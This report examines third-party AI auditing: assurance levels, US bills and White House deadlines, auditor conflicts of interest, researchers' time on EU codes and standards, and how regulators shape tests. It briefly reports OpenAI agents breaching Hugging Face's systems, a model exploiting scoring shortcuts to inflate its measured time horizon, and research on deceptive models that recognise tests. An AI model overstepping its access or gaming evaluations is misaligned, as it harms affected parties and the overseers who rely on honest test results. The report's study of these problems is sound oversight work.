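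Developers have some good reasons for caution. An evaluator with grey-box access might work out a model's size and design, and one that works for several companies could unintentionally carry ideas between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and on-site review rooms, which other industries already use. But these measures take staff time, and the people who understand the model best are usually busy preparing to release it.

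### Four levels of assurance

An outsider can't tell from access to a model alone whether its developer follows its own safety rules. A company might pass every test and then let an unreleased model run unsupervised on its internal network. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its security, its internal use of AI and how managers make safety decisions. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit justifies.

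AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system and matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company. For example, the auditor can conclude that a chatbot's safeguards worked as the company claimed during three weeks in March, assuming the company supplied the version it sells and described its tests honestly.

At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's word and considers risks across the company. Suppose a developer claims that a safety committee approves every release. An AAL-2 auditor might compare the committee's minutes with release dates, interview its members and find that the company released two models before the committee met. The auditor could then draw a conclusion about how the company makes decisions that testing the models could not support.

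AAL-3 would involve checking even more assumptions and cover the full range of the company's relevant systems, processes and risks. AAL-4 would involve continuous verification, strong enough for the auditor to rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither is technically or organisationally feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

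This means nobody can currently sell an audit that would catch a determined and competent liar. An AAL-1 audit can still catch carelessness and exaggeration, which are probably more common. But if an official reads "independently audited" as a guarantee that a company has hidden nothing, the audit will make the official less careful. Publishing the audit's level next to its conclusion would help prevent this.

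Audit results also go out of date quickly, because a developer can change a model, its surrounding software or its filters within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. Developers would then need repeated audits, which would give evaluators steadier income and much more routine work.

### The new demand from Washington

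SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The voluntary accord they signed in September contained no dates, and the White House published a timetable on 3 December.

By the end of December, each company must also announce a roadmap for technical safety controls and form an internal team to monitor model safety. It must adopt minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by the same date. The timetable has no deadline for the auditors to finish.

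Oddly, the auditors arrive a month before the standards they would presumably check. An auditor could use that month to learn how the company works or to criticise the draft standards, which might be more useful than checking the final version. But Brundage and colleagues stress that an audit needs meaningful standards to measure a company against, and here each company will write its own.

The companies also had only four weeks from the announcement to hire an auditor, although they may have begun looking after the September accord. A specialist group with 30 researchers can't take on six such complicated companies at short notice. Large accounting and consulting firms have staff and standard contracts, so they may well win some of this work and then hire safety researchers or subcontract to them. A company could also keep its promise on 31 December by signing a contract for a very small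 audit.

Congress is considering bills that could create more durable demand for outside evaluators. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare three bills that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish an evaluation regime and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law, and they differ in who would do the testing.

#### Private verifiers in FRONTIER and MONITOR

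The FRONTIER Act would create two private markets, one for auditors and one for licensed *independent verification organisations* (IVOs). According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, a "large" frontier developer would need an annual audit of whether it followed its own safety framework. These developers have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in development spending, would also need an IVO to judge whether its framework and safeguards are good enough.

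That second job is much harder because the summary defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance that the same model helps someone start an epidemic. A test can provide evidence about the epidemic risk, but someone still has to estimate the benefits and decide how to weigh them against the possible deaths.

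The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would let IVOs demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. They would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, which would make it harder for a developer to delay or soften bad news. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether the fixes were adequate. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

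Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Hashim and colleagues, the new version contains no binding federal safety standards and no longer overrides stronger state laws, but it still relies on IVOs.

So does the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It goes further than FRONTIER by requiring government approval before a company can release an advanced model. A failed or unfinished assessment could delay a product worth billions, so developers would have a strong reason to pay for fast verifiers. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had earlier praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" working within AI companies.

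#### Government testers in SAFE

The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. According to Hashim and colleagues, the evaluators would test models before a company released them or used them internally, and models would have to meet government standards. This would create many more public jobs for evaluators and fewer private contracts.

SAFE is still a discussion draft. When its sponsors published an outline in November, they were seeking advice on the text from experts and safety leaders, according to Representative Don Beyer, quoted in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. That is a long time for fast-improving models to go without government testing, but the government would need at least some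 of that time to recruit testers.

### Conflicts of interest

An early dispute about paid auditors concerned SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor of California's current law. The bill would have required developers to hire third-party auditors. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it while the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, held shares in Gray Swan. Critics said the company stood to gain from the audit requirement. Hendrycks gave up his shares in July 2024 and said he would continue to advise Gray Swan without pay.

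Hendrycks had warned about the dangers of AI well before Gray Swan existed, so his shares in it are a poor explanation for his views. The critics still had a point, because a legislator who asks whether the state needs audits should know if the expert answering would profit from them. Giving up the shares was a better response than asking people to trust him.

Similar overlaps exist today even where no one owns shares. In September 2026, a group of organisations urged the Senate to require independent audits of AI models, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026). The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and FAR.AI, which earns money from evaluation contracts with the EU. Brundage and colleagues recommend rapid growth in auditing, and several of them work for organisations that could sell audits.

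Expertise explains much of evaluators' involvement in policy debates. People who test models for a living are the most likely to know what current tests miss, and a rule that excluded them would leave legislators with worse advice. Donors create a subtler problem when they fund both an evaluator and the groups campaigning for evaluations. An evaluator that depends on donors who fear catastrophe may be tempted to find too much danger, just as one that depends on a client's fees may be tempted to find too little. Publishing methods and letting others repeat the tests would help with both problems.

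#### When the client pays

Letting developers pay their own auditors is the more serious problem because it affects the findings a regulator would rely on. A developer that dislikes this year's report can hire a gentler auditor next year. The auditor knows this and may soften the report without a bribe or a lie, for example by testing for two weeks instead of four or by calling a failure "an area for improvement".

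There is good experimental evidence on auditor independence from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In a 2013 study, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their emissions.

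The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't know how much the central pool achieved alone. Smoke is also easier to measure than the risk that a model will escape control. With a handful of frontier developers and few qualified evaluators, random assignment might often send the only available cyber specialist to a company that needs a biologist. But AI auditors, like those in the experiment, should report more honestly when the company they are judging doesn't control their income and someone may check their work.

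#### The proposed remedies

FRONTIER adopts part of this approach. Its July text would bar a developer from tying an annual auditor's pay to the result, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. To get a licence, IVOs would have to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. The Commerce Department could order a further assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, much as the researchers in Gujarat had people repeat pollution measurements.

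The developer would still hire its own IVO. A fixed fee removes the reward for a favourable result in one year, but the IVO could still favour the developer in the hope of being hired again. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without "truly independent verification" and records made at the time of events.

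Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues that competition and revocable licences will keep verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could improve verifiers' methods, but it could also make them more eager to please developers, who choose between them. Losing a licence would be a severe punishment, but catastrophes are rare, and a careless verifier might work for ten years before one exposed it. The effectiveness of the threat will therefore depend on how often the government repeats the verifiers' work.

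The bill would also make a licensed IVO immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless someone could prove that the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, a small non-profit might never accept the work, since claims from a single disaster could bankrupt it. But the immunity would also cover negligence, so deterring negligence would be mostly up to the government.

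Pooled funding would address the hiring problem more directly. Developers could pay a levy based on their size, and a public body could use the money to assign evaluators. FRONTIER already includes a modest precedent, a registration fee that large developers would pay to cover the cost of a public register. Congress could extend the fee to cover verification without using taxpayer money. Brundage and colleagues say the industry should urgently explore payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also recommend standard terms of engagement, to prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

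The government could also do the testing itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) considers a proposal to build a private assessment industry from scratch, and notes that a government-run system could be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier developers. It adds that mandatory government review has force only if the agency has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

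The main argument for private verifiers, given in the *Washington Examiner* article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, is that the necessary tests don't exist yet, and several organisations trying different methods may invent better ones than one agency would. King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* similarly praises the bill for keeping detailed technical standards out of law, because capabilities and best practices will change.

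These arguments support having many organisations develop tests, but they don't require the developer to choose which of them judges its model. A government could fund several competing research groups and have its own staff, or an evaluator it assigned, do the final assessment. That would keep most of the benefits of competition while removing the worst incentive. The AI Office's contracts already work somewhat like this.

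### Research that paying customers don't request

Even an honest, well-paid evaluator has limited time. An evaluator with ten researchers might sign contracts with six developers. If each developer releases four models a year and each evaluation takes four people a month, the contracts will use 96 person-months, or eight researchers for the whole year. The other two will have to improve the tests, train new staff and do all the research that no client has commissioned.

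The research most at risk helps everyone but earns little for the organisation doing it. An evaluator might spend six months discovering that its best-selling test measures the wrong thing. The result would be valuable to regulators and competing evaluators, but the evaluator would lose its product. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend as notoriously difficult to construct, so there are probably many such flaws to find.

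Donors or governments will probably have to pay for most research into better auditing. No one can yet perform an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit, so evaluators can't charge for one. Someone must first work out, for example, how to verify which model a company is running without exposing its secrets. An evaluator whose clients will accept AAL-1 has little reason to do this research, and those clients may not want an audit that could catch them lying.

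Contracts can also restrict what evaluators publish. A researcher who finds the same flaw in three developers' models may have signed confidentiality agreements that prevent her from saying so. That finding might matter more to alignment researchers than any of the individual results, but no single client has paid for it.

A well-designed law could offset some of this. Under the July text of FRONTIER, an organisation seeking a licence would have to explain how it would keep its methods up to date with changes in AI, and the government would revoke the licence if those methods became obsolete. Verifiers would then have a commercial reason to spend part of their fees on research. They would still choose research that protected their licences, such as methods for testing next year's models.

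Working with developers, paid or unpaid, can also let outsiders do research they couldn't do alone. In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI trained models to behave less deceptively, then examined whether the improvement was real or whether the models had partly learned to recognise tests. This alignment research required access to models that only a developer could provide. An evaluator that refused all contact with developers would keep its independence but couldn't do such work.

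## Researchers' time spent on codes, standards and compliance reports

Some of the help researchers give regulators does not appear in any budget. A scientist who spends a week commenting on a draft code doesn't charge for her time, but she does a week less research. Money can't easily replace that week. A donor can pay for ten new evaluators and have them at work within a year or two, but few people have long experience of studying how an AI system might deceive its developer, and regulators, standards bodies and companies all want their help.

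### Drafting the Code of Practice

The EU's legislators added general-purpose models to the AI Act late and left the duties vague. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that formal standards would have taken too long to fill in the details, so the Act also provided for a code of practice. The code's drafters had nine months. In its call for participants, the European AI Office (2024) said this deadline required an "efficient and streamlined" process.

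Nearly 1,000 participants joined the online opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They included AI developers, companies that build on their models, copyright holders, civil-society groups and academics. They worked in four groups covering transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical mitigation, and governance.

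The chairs published a first draft in November, a second on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025. After each draft, the groups met online, one group a day. The chairs invited some participants to speak, and the others could respond through interactive tools, according to EOC's *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. Participants could also comment in writing, usually within two weeks. The meetings on the second draft were in mid-January, so participants who prepared for them presumably read it over the Christmas holidays. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, about two months late.

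The 13 chairs and vice-chairs, including Oliver and Peukert, wrote the drafts. Four handled transparency and copyright, and the other nine ran the three groups on systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical mitigation. His vice-chairs were Daniel Privitera, who was also a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had helped set up the UK's AI Security Institute. Matthias Samwald, who studies AI at the Medical University of Vienna, chaired the group on risk assessment. The governance group's vice-chairs were Markus Anderljung of the research organisation GovAI and Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford.

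### An estimate of the time

Nobody seems to have published how many hours these people worked, so any total depends on guesses. The estimate below counts only safety researchers. It multiplies people by hours and divides the result by 1,720, the number of hours the EU has used as a standard working year when costing research grants. The nine chairs and vice-chairs, the 40 weeks between the opening meeting and publication, and the pool of roughly 1,000 participants are on record, while the inputs marked "assumed" are guesses.

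| | Low case | High case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly hours for each chair or vice-chair (assumed) | 8 | 20 |
| Subtotal for 9 people over 40 weeks | 2,880 hours | 7,200 hours |
| Safety researchers among the other participants (assumed) | 50 | 150 |
| Hours each of them spent in total (assumed) | 20 | 80 |
| Subtotal for participants | 1,000 hours | 12,000 hours |
| All hours | 3,880 | 19,200 |
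| Working years, at 1,720 hours each | 2.3 | 11.2 |

In the low case, a chair works one day a week, and 5 per cent of participants are safety researchers who attend three meetings and read three drafts. In the high case, a chair works half-time, and 15 per cent of participants are safety researchers who each spend ten full days on the Code. Counting all nine chairs and vice-chairs as safety researchers overstates their number, since Marietje Schaake, who chaired the governance group, is a former member of the European Parliament. The table leaves out officials, company lawyers and everyone who has since had to interpret the Code.

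Even the high estimate is less than one year's work for the 15 researchers FAR.AI employed before its expansion, so the Code didn't take a large share of the field's time. But in the low estimate, the nine chairs and vice-chairs did about three-quarters of the work, and an hour of Bengio's time is harder to replace than an hour of a typical participant's.

### What researchers put into the Code

The main argument for spending this time is that someone would have written the Code anyway. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that industry had a significant influence on the text even with independent experts in charge. Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, while academics and civil-society groups had no equivalent. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) justified this by noting that the Code was mainly addressed to developers. If safety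 researchers had not taken part, the people with the most detailed knowledge of AI models would have been employees of the companies the Code was meant to constrain.

A few provisions closely resemble earlier research by the people who drafted them. Bengio, who chaired the group responsible for mitigation, co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposes building AI systems with the kind of quantitative guarantees that the Code lists among its examples of safety measures. Anderljung was the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which recommended risk assessments before release and outside scrutiny of models. The Code requires both from signatories, with exceptions for outside scrutiny.

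Other provisions draw on work by people who were not chairs. The Code requires signatories to take elicitation seriously, and METR had published guidelines on elicitation in March 2024, six months before drafting began. Another of the Code's examples is "model organisms", a term that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic applied to deliberately misaligned models in 2023.

These are resemblances, and there seems to be no public record of who proposed which sentence. The link to Bengio's work is the most convincing because the idea is unusual and few people in the process had worked on it. Many people had called for outside scrutiny by 2024, so Anderljung's paper may have made little difference to that clause. The figure of 20 business days for most evaluations has no obvious source in the research literature, though it could affect evaluators' work more than any of these ideas.

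Some provisions also matter more than others. A company can ignore quantitative guarantees, since the Code offers them only as an example. The elicitation requirement applies to every signatory, and without it a low-effort test would satisfy the Code. If researchers' participation secured even that one requirement, a few years of their combined time was well spent. The benefit is smaller if companies use their considerable discretion to do the minimum, and Meta's refusal to sign reduces it further.

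Researchers may also have to redo much of this work. The European AI Office noted that the Code can be replaced by a harmonised standard, a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows a suitable standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. Standards bodies work very differently from the group that drafted the Code.

### Standards committees

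Europe's AI standards come from Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC established in June 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards supporting the AI Act by April 2025, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. It later moved the deadline to August 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set a target of the last quarter of 2026, about three and a half years after the request. By comparison, the Code took less than ten months from its opening meeting.

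JTC 21 is mainly working on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so it covers risk management, data quality and human oversight. Very little of this work requires an expert on whether a frontier model might resist its operators. That is probably fortunate for alignment research, because the committee uses a lot of labour. More than 300 experts from 24 countries attended a four-day meeting in Stavanger, Norway, in May 2025, and over 1,000 more belonged to the national committees behind them, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*. If all 300 attended for four eight-hour days, the meeting took 9,600 person-hours, or 5.6 working years, which is more than twice the low estimate for safety researchers' work on the whole Code.

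Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and has followed the committee closely, describes heated disputes over its working methods, governance and rules for participation. He attributes them to a conflict between meeting the Act's deadline and producing sound standards that most experts accept. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work by having a small group of already active experts finish the six most delayed drafts. Choosing from experts who were already active favours those whose employers had paid for them to take part.

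The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that experts have to apply to join the committee, and some of the national bodies that nominate them charge fees. A large technology company can assign an employee to the committee for five years and send her to every meeting. A university researcher on a three-year contract would struggle to do the same, and she would have few publications to show for it when she applied for her next job. According to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's request to the standards bodies explicitly demands measures to help organisations other than large companies take part. JTC 21 has a task group on inclusiveness, which reviews ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a guide to the committees for people who can't follow them full-time. But the European Ombudsman has handled a complaint about AI standardisation.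 The complainant had earlier questioned the Commission about the transparency of the process and the committee's mix of experts.

The international equivalent is SC 42, a joint committee of the standards organisations ISO and IEC. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in December 2023 and covers how an organisation should manage its AI work, including policies, responsibilities and records. An auditor can check these without running a model. A safety researcher who joined SC 42 might spend years negotiating definitions before the committee worked on anything like a dangerous-capability test.

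In February 2024 the US Commerce Department announced a looser arrangement, a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and non-profits to help its AI Safety Institute develop guidance on subjects such as red-teaming and capability evaluation. Members worked unpaid, under the kind of agreement that Scale AI later signed. This suited well-funded organisations that could benefit from knowing the institute's plans. The consortium's subjects were closer to frontier safety than JTC 21's, but there is no public count of the hours its members gave, so nobody can say whether it took much time from research.

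### The International AI Safety Report

The UK government pays for some of this work. The International AI Safety Report summarises the evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it creates and how developers can reduce them. Governments agreed to it at a summit in 2023, and Bengio chairs it. The AI Security Institute hosts its secretariat but does not employ the writers.

*International Resource* (2025), an April procurement notice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, names Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, as the supplier for the 2025/2026 edition of the report. For £720,000, Mila was to find, "contract, employ and pay" the technical specialists who write the report, along with designers, proofreaders and other staff. The department later gave the contract's dates as 3 June 2025 to 31 March 2026.

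The department did not invite competing bids. It argued that the writers had to be accountable to Bengio, whom ministers had appointed personally, and that no other organisation could provide that accountability. It also said that Mila had the largest concentration of deep learning researchers of any academic institution. Both reasons are plausible, but the arrangement leaves the government dependent on one scientist and his former students and colleagues for its main summary of the field. If Bengio lost interest, the department would have to replace both the chair and the writers' employer.

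At £100,000 a year per writer, the sum would pay for about seven working years if all of it went to writers, or a little over five if a quarter went to editing, design and administration. These costs are guesses, but they put the paid work on one edition within the range of the estimate for the Code. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, and many were advisers and reviewers whose time would add to these figures.

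Paying the writers, rather than relying on volunteers, means that a young researcher without a generous employer can afford to take part. But it also creates temporary jobs that compete directly with research posts. Governments get a shared account of the evidence, so they don't each have to commission their own. The report doesn't bind anyone, so its writers have less direct influence on companies than the Code's drafters had.

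Bengio and Privitera worked on the International AI Safety Report and the EU's Code of Practice at the same time. The report's first full edition came out in the same month that the Code's working groups discussed their second draft. Bengio then founded LawZero in June 2025, before the drafters had finished the Code. His public duties evidently didn't stop him from starting an ambitious research programme, although he might have started it earlier without them.

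### Safety staff inside the developers

Company employees probably do far more of this work than the volunteers. The European and Californian rules each require a safety framework and reports on new models, and many companies also publish a system card. The same test results can go into several of these documents, but their readers and legal requirements differ, so someone has to reconcile the documents.

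OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) gives one example of how a framework creates work. OpenAI had already warned that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Staff then gathered more evidence and ran more evaluations before the company concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first OpenAI model to do so. As a result, researchers had to build stronger safeguards, and others had to show that those safeguards resisted attack.

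The average system card in *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* contains about five internal evaluations. If one person spent the Code's 20 business days on each, evaluating one model would take about 100 working days. This estimate is rough, because automated tests take much less than 20 days and a laboratory trial with human volunteers takes much more. It also leaves out writing, legal review and answering regulators' questions.

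Some of this work began before the AI Act became law and would continue if every law disappeared. OpenAI, for example, published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023 and the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Legal duties make it harder for companies to stop this work when they are busy, and also add readers who can demand more detail.

No developer publishes a breakdown of how its safety staff spend their time, but three former OpenAI employees described their jobs in an open letter to the company's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. OpenAI fired the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in 2026, reportedly over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. They deny being the source of a leak to the press.

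Korbak studied whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning. He was also METR's technical contact during an investigation into an incident in which OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Balesni worked on misalignment research, alignment evaluations and the same investigation. Wang, who had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, helped run OpenAI's programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

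Their accounts suggest that the same people do both compliance work and research, often in the same week. An outside investigator needs someone inside the company who understands the model well enough to answer questions, and that person is likely to be a researcher. Korbak's work with METR may have taken time from his own studies, but it may also have given him a real case of the behaviour he studied, which would be hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

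The people who run these teams have a similarly mixed job. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead capability evaluations, threat models and safeguards. The salary was $555,000 a year plus equity, which suggests how hard it is to find someone who can do all three. The previous head had stepped down earlier that year, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. In July 2026, the company's head of safety was reportedly leaving too, and one executive was to take charge of both research and safety (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). A shared manager could protect researchers from too many compliance tasks or move them onto whatever the next launch requires.

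Commercial priorities explain the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team better than regulation does. *Obsolete* notes that OpenAI disbanded the team, which worked on how to build smarter-than-human AI safely, in May 2024. The company kept its preparedness work, which could look like a shift from alignment to compliance. But the AI Act didn't enter into force until August of that year, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, publicly criticised OpenAI's safety culture when he left.

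The most informative departure is David Robinson's. He led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he had worked on the reports for 12 launches in three and a half years, an average of one every three and a half months. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) describes his role as leading transparency work on the safety team.

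In an essay for *The Atlantic* explaining his decision, Robinson praised his colleagues but wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI's method was to release a model, look for problems and improve the safeguards. Robinson argued that this guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures grow as models become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring.

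Robinson's published complaint was about the pace of launches, not about paperwork keeping researchers from alignment. A report that has to accompany a launch must be written at the same pace. A writer with three months can ask for a doubtful test to be run again, but in the final week he may only be able to describe the doubt. Robinson wanted AI companies to adopt the layers of backup and slow planning found in nuclear power plants, and to develop a new science of controlling autonomous systems. He did not think new rules would be enough. This is one former employee's judgement, and OpenAI disputes that it is careless, but few people have had a better view of how much a safety report can change before a model's release.

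## How regulators' needs shape the tests

Launch dates limit what a safety report can contain, and the officials who read it also face constraints. Few are trained AI researchers, they have to compare reports from several companies, and a company that dislikes their conclusion can hire very good lawyers to challenge it. They therefore prefer *legible tests*, whose methods and results an official without specialist training can check, compare and defend.

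### What an official needs from a test

An official who suspects that a new model is dangerously good at hacking wants a test that a second team can repeat with the same result. She also wants to compare that result with those for other developers' models, and to rerun the test cheaply whenever the developer updates this one. If the developer contests her finding, she has to defend it.

| Need | What it favours | What it tends to exclude |
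| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeatable | Fixed tasks with automatic scoring | Open-ended probing, in which each expert tries something different |
| Comparable | The same tasks, tools and budget for every model | Elicitation tailored to one model |
| Cheap to rerun | Automated question sets | Trials with human volunteers |
| Defensible | Simple counts and limits set in advance | Evidence from a model's internals that only specialists can judge |

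The time and expert effort a test requires have a large effect on whether evaluators run it. In 2024 the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) described three tiers of testing. Automated tests come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If they find something worrying, experts spend another week or two trying to draw more out of the model. Full red-teaming and trials with volunteers come last and can take several weeks. This is a sensible way to ration experts' time, but if the automated tests miss a dangerous skill, nobody looks further. The institute said it was an open question how well the quicker tests predict the results of the more intensive ones, and it advised against making strong claims from automated testing alone.

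Comparing developers is hard because a model's score depends partly on its *harness*, the software through which it uses tools, keeps track of its work and retries failed steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators first decide what claim they want to support. To compare models, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and choose the harness or harnesses in advance. To find out what one model can do, they should use the strongest credible harness for it. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest attack the relevant adversary could carry out.

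OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, did better on long hacking exercises when its harness condensed earlier work and kept the important parts. An official who required a standard harness without this feature would find models easier to rank but would underestimate what GPT-5.5 can do.

The EU's Code of Practice puts strong elicitation ahead of easy comparison. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), testers must elicit as much capability from a model as likely attackers could, and must also match the way people will use it, for instance by adding tools, computing time or extra training. Two companies can therefore both comply and still produce scores that can't be compared with each other.

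The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises an EU regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, that covers the Commission's own evaluations of models and its proceedings over fines. The regulation lets companies comment in writing on preliminary findings and provides for access to the file. Its text on EUR-Lex cites legal certainty as a reason to specify how a company must open its model to testers. In a proceeding over a fine, an official can defend a count of solved tasks much more easily than a researcher's interpretation of activity inside the model, even if the researcher is right.

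### A score close to the limit

Simple counts are less conclusive than they seem. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards for any model that can complete 20 per cent of a certain class of hacking tasks. A model solves 7 of 50 test tasks, or 14 per cent, and the company reports that the model is below the limit.

But the 50 tasks are only a sample of the tasks an attacker might face. The 95 per cent Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the true success rates compatible with a sample, runs from about 7 to 26 per cent, so the testers can't show that the model is below the limit.

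Testers can conclude that a model is above or below a limit *p* only if its score on *n* tasks differs from *p* by more than 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 50 tasks and a limit of 20 per cent, that is about 11 percentage points. The model would have to solve 4 tasks or fewer to be clearly below the limit and 16 or more to be clearly above it, so any score from 5 to 15 is inconclusive.

If the model kept solving 14 per cent of tasks, testers would need about 170 tasks to show that it was below the limit, so experts would have to write 120 more. Rerunning the existing 50 is much cheaper, but it only shows how consistently the model solves them. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent. If 20 of them depend on the same trick, the sample contains less information than its size suggests.

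Now suppose the testers spend another week on elicitation, giving the model better tools and more time, and it solves 12 of the 50 tasks, or 24 per cent. Its score is now above the 20 per cent limit, although neither the model nor the tasks have changed. The new interval runs from about 14 to 37 per cent, so the testers still haven't proved that the true rate is above the limit, but the company can no longer say that it is safely below.

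OpenAI cites a UK AISI hacking exercise in which testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report a score that is still rising as a lower bound. A developer that wants to stay under a limit can therefore use a standard harness and a modest budget, without falsifying anything.

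Tests can also overstate a model's ability. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the time a person would need for the longest tasks the model can complete with a given reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. People then reviewed the runs that automatic scoring had marked as successful and found that the model had succeeded in some of them by exploiting shortcuts in the tasks or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

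Officials also have to decide what happens when the evidence is unclear. Passing every model that scores below 20 per cent favours the company, because a model that can really complete 25 per cent of such tasks would still pass a 50-task test about one time in six. Requiring the whole interval to be below the limit protects the public better, but companies will have to pay for longer tests or restrict some harmless models. Officials should settle in the rule which mistake is worse, because statistics can't.

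UK AISI *preregisters* its tests, which makes it harder to adjust the method after seeing a result. Before staff get access to a model, they write down their methods, scoring and the kinds of claim they expect to make, and senior colleagues review the plan. They leave the exact prompts undecided because they can't tune them without the model. The institute also recommended giving partial credit on difficult tasks, so that officials can see when a model is approaching a limit.

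### Why capability tests fit better than propensity tests

One success proves that a model can do a task. If a model breaks into a test network, its developer can dispute how often it would succeed or whether criminals could get the same help, but not whether it has the skill. In a propensity test, evaluators usually hope to see no misbehavior, and they need a great many runs without any to learn much.

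Suppose a model works through 300 independent simulated office tasks and never misbehaves, for example by deleting a colleague's files or hiding a mistake. If its true rate of misbehaviour is *r*, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *r*)^300. That chance drops to 5 per cent when *r* is about 1 per cent, so testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent.

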